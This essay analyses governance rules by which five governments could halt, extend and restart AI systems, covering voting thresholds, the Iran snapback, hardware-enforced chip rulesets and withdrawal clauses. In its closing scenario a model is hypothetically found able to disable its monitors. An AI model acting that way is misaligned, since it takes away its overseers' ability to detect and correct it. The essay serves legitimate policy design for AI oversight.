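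**The grid system.** An abrupt stop can cause the accident it was meant to prevent. Perez gives the example of process plants, where trained operators have to shut equipment down in a set order because a sudden stop can release the dangerous material inside. On a railway, halting one train affects others across the network. Engineers who switched off a grid's control system without preparation might cause a blackout, which is why *C* is so large in the table. The harm from a dangerous system is also more limited here because this one controls a single grid. Justifying a stop would take at least four independent votes to halt.

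That changes if the operators can take over by hand. Suppose a practised changeover cuts the cost of a wrongful halt from $2 billion to $50 million. The threshold falls from 33% to 1.2%, and the pause default becomes the cheaper one. The same is true of a hospital whose staff can return to an older method for a month without endangering patients. For systems like these, paying for a safe way to stop may do more to settle the choice of default than further argument about the system's dangers.

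## Writing the rules for halting, extending and resuming

A halt body can require a different number of votes to halt a system, to extend the halt and to let the system resume. Any rule that reduces one potential holdout's power to block a decision may increase another's.

| Rule | Holdout it disarms | Holdout it creates | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halting takes fewer votes than resuming | A government shielding its own system from a halt | A cautious minority that keeps a safe system off | Repaired systems stay off |
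| Two members can start a halt that soon expires | A government that delays an urgent stop | Two rivals that keep starting new halts | Several halts in a row rest on the same evidence |
| A majority can extend a halt | A government that waits for the expiry date | The member with the deciding vote in an even split | The same members extend every halt without new tests |
| Reversed consensus: evaluators' findings halt a system unless every member objects | A government that disputes every finding against its own companies | A member that refuses to overturn a mistaken finding | Evaluators' posts stay empty, or governments ignore the findings |

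### Unequal thresholds

Many industrial sites make it easier to stop work than to restart it. US rules for offshore oil and gas let anyone on a platform stop a task that poses an imminent danger, and the others must comply at once. Safety managers call this stop-work authority. Work resumes when the person with ultimate authority on the platform decides that the danger has passed and records the decision in writing. A worker who smells gas can therefore stop work without persuading a supervisor who is behind schedule, though whoever controls the restart can still refuse to let work resume. The arrangement is failing if workers are afraid to use it, or if work resumes before anyone has looked for a leak.

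Governments can't simply copy this. A worker gains little by stopping a job, and most stops are short, but a government may benefit from stopping a rival's AI system, and the tests could take weeks. In the five-member example, letting any one member order a halt stops 41% of safe systems. Requiring two votes cuts that to 8% and still stops more than 99% of dangerous systems.

The thresholds for halting and resuming also have to be chosen together. Suppose halting takes *h* votes in a body of *n* members, resuming takes *r*, and every member wants one or the other. If *h* + *r* equals *n* + 1, exactly one side has enough votes, so the system's previous state doesn't affect the outcome. If the sum is higher, some splits leave both sides without enough votes, and the current state continues. If the sum is lower, some splits give both sides enough votes, and the system could be halted and resumed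 repeatedly.

| Votes to halt | Votes to resume | What happens when five members disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | Any split leaves the system as it was |
| 3 | 5 | One or two members can block a restart but cannot start a halt |
| 3 | 3 | The majority always prevails |
| 2 | 4 | Two members who want the system off always prevail |
| 1 | 3 | One or two members can halt the system, and the others can restart it |

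Dziuda and Loeper's warning about resistance to a first halt applies when halting takes three votes and resuming takes five. If halting takes two votes and resuming takes four, members have no reason to fear getting stuck in a halt, because whether the system is running or halted today doesn't affect the next vote. But two very cautious governments could then keep a safe system off indefinitely, unless the halt has an expiry date.

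### Short halts and majority extensions

In an emergency, the body may have to act before anyone can finish testing. Suppose any two of the five governments can halt a system for 14 days. At $100 million a day, as in the earlier example, a wrongful halt would cost $1.4 billion. Two votes halt about 8% of safe systems, so the average cost is about $114 million per safe system the body considers. If one vote were enough, the average would be about $573 million.

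The time limit means little if the same two governments can order another halt on day 15. Twenty-six halts of 14 days would cover almost a year. A drafter can prevent this by requiring new evidence for a second halt and letting independent evaluators decide whether the evidence is new. The halt should also last long enough for the tests. If evaluators need 30 days, a 14-day halt ends before they finish.

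A short halt also needs a workable rule for extensions. If extending takes unanimity, as with the thirty-day emergency measures in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, a government that opposes the halt only has to wait for it to expire. If three of the five can extend it, one government can't end the halt that way. Under this rule, if nobody changes their mind during the first 14 days, 94% of dangerous systems and 0.9% of safe ones stay off after day 14. Under unanimity, 33% of dangerous systems stay off. The second vote ends about nine in ten wrongful halts and about one in twenty justified ones.

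Extension by majority vote would also have prevented the bargaining over EU sanctions renewals, where one government could demand a favour from 26 others. However, three governments could use it to keep a competitor's system off for years. One safeguard is to require more votes as the halt gets longer. A wrongful halt does more harm the longer it lasts, so members should need stronger evidence of danger to continue it.

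### The Iran snapback

The UN Security Council used a form of reversed consensus when it lifted sanctions on Iran. In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from the sanctions. The other parties were the Council's five permanent members, Germany and the EU. If Iran later broke the deal, Russia or China could veto new sanctions, so the Council wrote a way round the veto into Resolution 2231. UN News (2025) explains how this "snapback" works:

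1. A party to the deal notifies the Council that another party has seriously failed to keep its commitments.
2. Within 30 days, the Council votes on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief.
3. If the resolution fails, the old sanctions return automatically.

Because the Council votes on continuing the relief, a veto can only help to bring the sanctions back.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom started the process on 28 August 2025. South Korea, which held the Council's presidency, introduced the required resolution on 8 September (Security Council Report, 2025). On 19 September, only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to continue the relief; nine members voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. Even if Russia and China had secured the nine votes a resolution needs,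 France, the United Kingdom or the United States could have vetoed it.

A week later, Russia and China proposed extending the deal's timetable by six months to allow more talks. The Council rejected that by the same margin, and the sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September.

The Europeans had a reason to act then because their power to restore sanctions was due to expire on 18 October. They had offered to extend it if Iran resumed cooperation with inspectors, dealt with concerns about its enriched uranium and returned to negotiations, but France said Iran had refused to take concrete steps. Anyone with a temporary power to restore a halt may similarly use it shortly before it expires, even if more talks might have helped.

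### When members deny that the trigger was valid

Russia does not accept that the sanctions returned. Its representative told the Council, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback," according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. Russia accused the three European governments of breaking the deal themselves. China blamed the United States, which had abandoned the deal, for Iran's reduced compliance. Britain replied that Resolution 2231 requires only a notice from a party that believes another has seriously failed to perform.

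The two sides also disagree about what happened on 18 October 2025. China, Russia and Iran say that Resolution 2231 expired that day and the Council stopped considering Iran's nuclear programme. The European governments and their supporters say that only the paragraphs suspending the sanctions expired (Security Council Report, *June 2026 Monthly Forecast*, 2026). The British reading fits the trigger's wording better, since that wording does not require anyone to prove the violation first. But when a trigger depends on one government's belief, others can easily call the result illegitimate.

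The snapback also left ordinary voting rules in place for choosing the people who monitor the sanctions. The Council's Iran sanctions committee formally exists again, but in September 2026 it still had no chair or panel of experts, according to *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (The National, 2026). The dispute over its chair has also delayed the choice of leaders for the Council's other committees. *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (Massoud, 2026) reports that by August this delay had lasted eight months, the longest in the Council's history.

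On 17 September 2026, eleven Security Council members voted to extend the expert panel's mandate, but Russia and China vetoed the extension. The mandate was due to end nine days later, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). The sanctions didn't depend on that vote, but without a panel it is harder to find out who is breaking them.

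The WTO's reversed consensus failed in a similar way, through appointments to its appeals court. An automatic AI halt also needs evaluators who stay in office until members choose their successors. Someone other than the governments involved should decide quickly whether the trigger was valid, while the system stays off.

A snapback could still be useful for restarting AI systems. Suppose four governments want to restart a repaired model and the fifth refuses because it might never get the model halted again. The four could offer a trial year in which any two members can restore the halt if the model fails an agreed test, so the fifth would risk less by agreeing. The fifth would feel safer still if any one member could restore the halt alone, but false alarms would be much more common.

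### The reverse veto

The snapback deliberately gave some governments a power that others had acquired almost by accident, which the legal scholar David Caron called a "reverse veto" in 1993. When the Security Council imposes sanctions with no end date, ending them takes another resolution, which any permanent member can veto. A permanent member can therefore keep the sanctions in place alone, even though it needed eight other votes to impose them.

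The sanctions on Iraq after its 1990 invasion of Kuwait showed how the power to veto the end of a measure could change the measure's purpose. President George H. W. Bush and the British prime minister, John Major, said several times that the sanctions must remain until Saddam Hussein had lost power. No Security Council resolution called for his removal, but either government could add that condition on its own because it could veto an end to the sanctions. Both governments softened their position in 1993.

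A halt body that stops a model until engineers fix a security flaw could face the same problem. Once the flaw is fixed, a member government might refuse to restart the model until the company shares its technology. If restarting requires unanimity, the other members can't hold that government to the original reason for the halt.

Adding an end date removes the reverse veto, but it gives power to members who want the halt to lapse. Alternatively, the decision that starts the halt could set a lower threshold for ending it. For example, members could agree that three votes are enough once the model passes a named test. They are more likely to accept this before the halt, when nobody yet has a reverse veto to give up.

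### Chips whose rules expire

Voting rules can't force a government to switch off its chips, and one that thinks a halt is invalid may refuse. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes building the rules into the hardware. Each AI chip would have a tamper-resistant processor that enforces a ruleset, such as a limit on the size of training runs. A small group of "approvers", probably major states or blocs, would sign each new ruleset. Each ruleset would expire after perhaps three months, and the chip would lock if nobody had installed a new one by then.

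If every approver has to sign each new rule, any of them can veto it, so the most risk-tolerant approver can block a stricter limit. But because the current rules expire, any approver can also shut down all the chips by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie are particularly concerned about an approver that secretly learns to bypass the lock on its own chips. It could then refuse to sign, leaving its rivals' chips locked while its own kept working.

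They suggest letting some of the approvers extend the current ruleset while all of them negotiate a new one. The number of signatures required makes a large difference. Suppose there are three approvers, rulesets expire four times a year, and each approver independently has a 10% chance of refusing each extension.

| Signatures needed to extend | Chance that chips lock at one expiry | Chance that they lock at least once in a year |
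|---|---|---|
| All three | 27% | 72% |
| Any two | 2.8% | 11% |
| Any one | 0.1% | 0.4% |

Requiring one signature prevents most lockouts, but a government could publicly approve a stricter ruleset while secretly extending the old one for chips in a hidden data centre. To make this harder, chips could report which version they are using, and the devices that sign rulesets could number their signatures so that no approver could sign two conflicting versions. Requiring two signatures also makes secret extensions harder, but it lets two approvers threaten a lockout to make demands of the third.

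The number of signatures an operating licence requires determines whether a chip runs or pauses by default. Aarne and Petrie also describe a licence that a signature from any one of several major states would keep valid. Disabling a chip would then require all of those states to withhold their signatures, so the chip would run by default. If the licence needed every state's signature, the chip would pause by default.

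Under Aarne and Petrie's "baseline ruleset", a chip whose ruleset expired would return to a fixed, restricted mode instead of shutting down completely. This mode would still allow small computations and perhaps most uses other than AI research and development. An approver could still hold up frontier research by refusing to sign, but it would have less power to threaten hospitals or businesses. They suggest that a veto may even be desirable for research chips, because development would then continue only with every major party's consent.

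They suggest that chips could permanently allow a baseline of approved uses, including running models that authorities have confirmed to be safe, though they expect this to be very difficult to build into early versions of the technology. The baseline would protect a hospital from a political dispute, but nobody, including a halt body, could withdraw the permission if a danger came to light later. A renewable permission with a long lifetime would be safer.

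### What should count as a reason to resume

Even with a good voting rule, members may disagree about what would justify a restart. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for guidance in earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, greenhouse gases and the ozone layer. None sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. They mainly cover members that want to leave before then.

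Finke assesses several possible conditions for relaxing limits on AI by their accuracy and verifiability. Accuracy is how well a condition tracks the real risk, and verifiability is how easily everyone can tell whether the condition holds.

| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | How someone could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date arrives | Low | High | Developers prepare large projects for the day after |
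| AI has caused no serious incidents | Medium | High | Someone who wants the limits to continue causes an incident |
| A joint international AI project exists | Medium | High | A state that must take part refuses to join |
| Safety research and society's preparations have advanced enough | High | Medium | Developers work towards the test without making AI safer |

The most accurate condition, whether it is safe to continue, is also the hardest to define. Members could ask a council of experts, but a government may weigh unemployment against the risk of rogue AI differently from the experts. A narrower question, such as whether a model resists attempts to make it produce harmful output, leaves less room for such disagreements.

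Even a narrow test can mislead, so the condition for restarting a system should specify who does the testing and for how long, as well as the passing score. Finke describes an experiment in which well-rewarded testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to get harmful output from an AI system. They often succeeded on individual test cases, but nobody succeeded on all ten. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If the condition for restarting had been that no tester could succeed on all ten, the system would have passed the first test and failed the second.

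An absence of incidents while limits are in force is mostly evidence about how existing systems behave, and only weak evidence about the more powerful ones that developers would build afterwards. One database that Finke cites lists 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. A condition based on the total could therefore keep a safe system off because criminals misused a different one.

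Finke recommends an agreement that limits the computing power used for AI training and ends after five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The members would have to agree to these conditions. If they didn't, they could agree to extend the limits for another two years or to end them.

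This gives members time to learn before they commit to a test, which is sensible when nobody yet knows what a good test would be. But the agreement lasts five years, and the default after that is to let developers train larger models. A government that wants this could refuse both the proposed conditions and the two-year extension. Finke assumes that NATO's 32 members and China would join. If each had a 1% chance of refusing an extension, there would be a 28% chance that at least one did. Finke suggests that a smaller group of members could approve the next phase, which would reduce this risk if the group didn't itself need unanimity.

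### Leaving when nobody can lift the halt

A member that can't end a halt by voting may withdraw so it can restart its system. Suppose a halt costs a government $100 million a day and another member's veto seems likely to keep it in place for three years. Staying would cost the government about $110 billion, while leaving after four months would cost about $12 billion. With a twelve-month notice period, it would lose $36.5 billion, so leaving would still be cheaper unless the other members imposed large penalties.

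Finke recommends requiring four months' notice of withdrawal and allowing it only in extraordinary circumstances. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* has a similar test but requires twelve months' notice. Finke's period is shorter because he worries that a country outside the agreement could acquire enough chips to catch up with the members while they are still bound by the limits. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a longer notice period might let that country overtake them. If no such country existed, Finke would not recommend a withdrawal clause.

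Scher and colleagues are more worried about a member leaving to build superintelligence. Under their treaty, a departing state must use the twelve months to hand over its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment, or make them permanently unusable. Inspectors would check that it could no longer develop dangerous AI. If it tried to do so after leaving, it could still face sabotage or military strikes. A government that wanted to restart a profitable model would gain little by withdrawing on those terms.

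But a government willing to break the agreement might ignore the exit terms too. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They suggest stronger options, such as mutual kill switches in each country's chip clusters or keeping important hardware in third countries. These would make leaving harder, but a government might refuse to join if it thought a rival could use a kill switch against it.

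Four months' notice is fairly short by historical standards, at the 28th percentile in a sample of 86 international agreements that Finke cites. If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties generally requires all members to consent before one can leave, so any member can veto another's departure. The exception is when the treaty's nature or the parties' intentions imply a right to withdraw.

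For members leaving a halt body, a notice period of twelve months is the better starting point when the main danger comes from the body's own members, and four months when a capable rival remains outside. Either way, a halt already in force should continue to bind the departing member during the notice period. A realistic way to restart a safe system by vote would do more to keep members in than a longer notice period, because it would give them less reason to leave.

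### A rule for five governments

The following rule is for AI systems already in use. It lets two members start a short halt and makes extensions harder to obtain over time.

1. Any two members can halt a system for 14 days by sending written evidence to the operator and the other members. The operator must follow a shutdown plan that it has prepared and practised in advance.
2. Three members can extend the halt by up to 60 days at a time. After day 180, an extension needs four votes.
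3. If members want extensions of different lengths, the halt lasts for the longest period that enough of them support. A vote for 60 days also counts as a vote for 30.
4. Four members can end the halt early during the first 14 days, three can do so from day 15 to day 180, and two can do so after that. Otherwise, the system restarts when the halt expires.
5. The halt notice must name the tests that would justify a restart. Independent evaluators carry them out and report before each vote.
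6. Members cannot halt the same system again without new evidence. The evaluators decide whether it is new, and they remain in office until three members agree on their successors.
7. A member can leave after twelve months' notice, and halts continue to bind it until then.

At every stage, the votes needed to keep the system off and the votes needed to restart it add up to six. Exactly one side can therefore prevail, provided that every member takes a position. Using the same error rates as before, and assuming that nobody changes their mind, the rule gives these results:

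| Period | Votes to keep the system off | Votes to restart it | Dangerous systems that stay off | Safe systems that stay off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days 1 to 14 | 2 | 4 | 99% | 8% |
| Days 15 to 180 | 3 | 3 | 94% | 0.9% |
| After day 180 | 4 | 2 | 74% | 0.05% |

**A real danger.** On 1 March, testers report that a model can disable its monitors. Four governments believe the report, but the fifth, whose hospitals rely on the model, doubts it. Two of the four order a halt that afternoon, and the hospitals switch to the backup methods in the shutdown plan. Evaluators reproduce the fault on 9 March. Before the halt expires, three governments vote to extend it by 60 days and a fourth votes for 30, so the halt is extended by 60.

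Engineers repair the fault, and the model passes the agreed tests in late April. The fifth government and two others vote to restart it. The remaining two want more time but can't block the restart. No single government could prevent the halt or make it permanent, although the halt depended on the host country obeying it.

Suppose two governments misread a report and halt a safe model. The evaluators can't reproduce the supposed fault, and on day six one of the two changes its mind. Four governments now want the model back, so they end the halt early. If both had remained convinced, the model would have restarted on day 15 because they lacked the third vote needed for an extension. At $100 million a day, their mistake could cost up to $1.4 billion, and patients could suffer if the backup methods were poor.

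The rule works less well if all five governments trust one laboratory that wrongly reports a danger, because they may start a halt and then extend it on the basis of the same error. The evaluators need their own staff and their own access to the model, or they will probably repeat the laboratory's error.

One of the five governments might vote to extend the halt on a dangerous model only if the others lower a tariff. If the other four vote on their evidence, its vote decides the outcome under majority rule only when they split two to two, which happens 15% of the time. Under unanimity, its vote would decide the outcome whenever the other four all supported the extension, which happens 41% of the time. Adding a separate veto to majority rule would restore the bargaining power it has under unanimity.

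After day 180, the government's vote becomes decisive 41% of the time under this rule too, because an extension needs one more vote whenever exactly three of the others support it. The three supporters could try to persuade the other opponent instead of the government, whereas under unanimity they would have nobody else to ask. If drafters consider this too risky, they could keep the threshold at three while the evaluators' latest tests still find the danger.

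Two governments could also threaten to halt a safe system unless its home country grants them a favour. They could cause up to 14 days of losses, even with weak evidence. The evaluators could block another halt based on the same evidence, but they couldn't prevent the first one. The threat would be weaker if the evaluators could cancel a halt within 48 hours when the notice contains no credible evidence of danger, but they might then cancel a justified halt by mistake.
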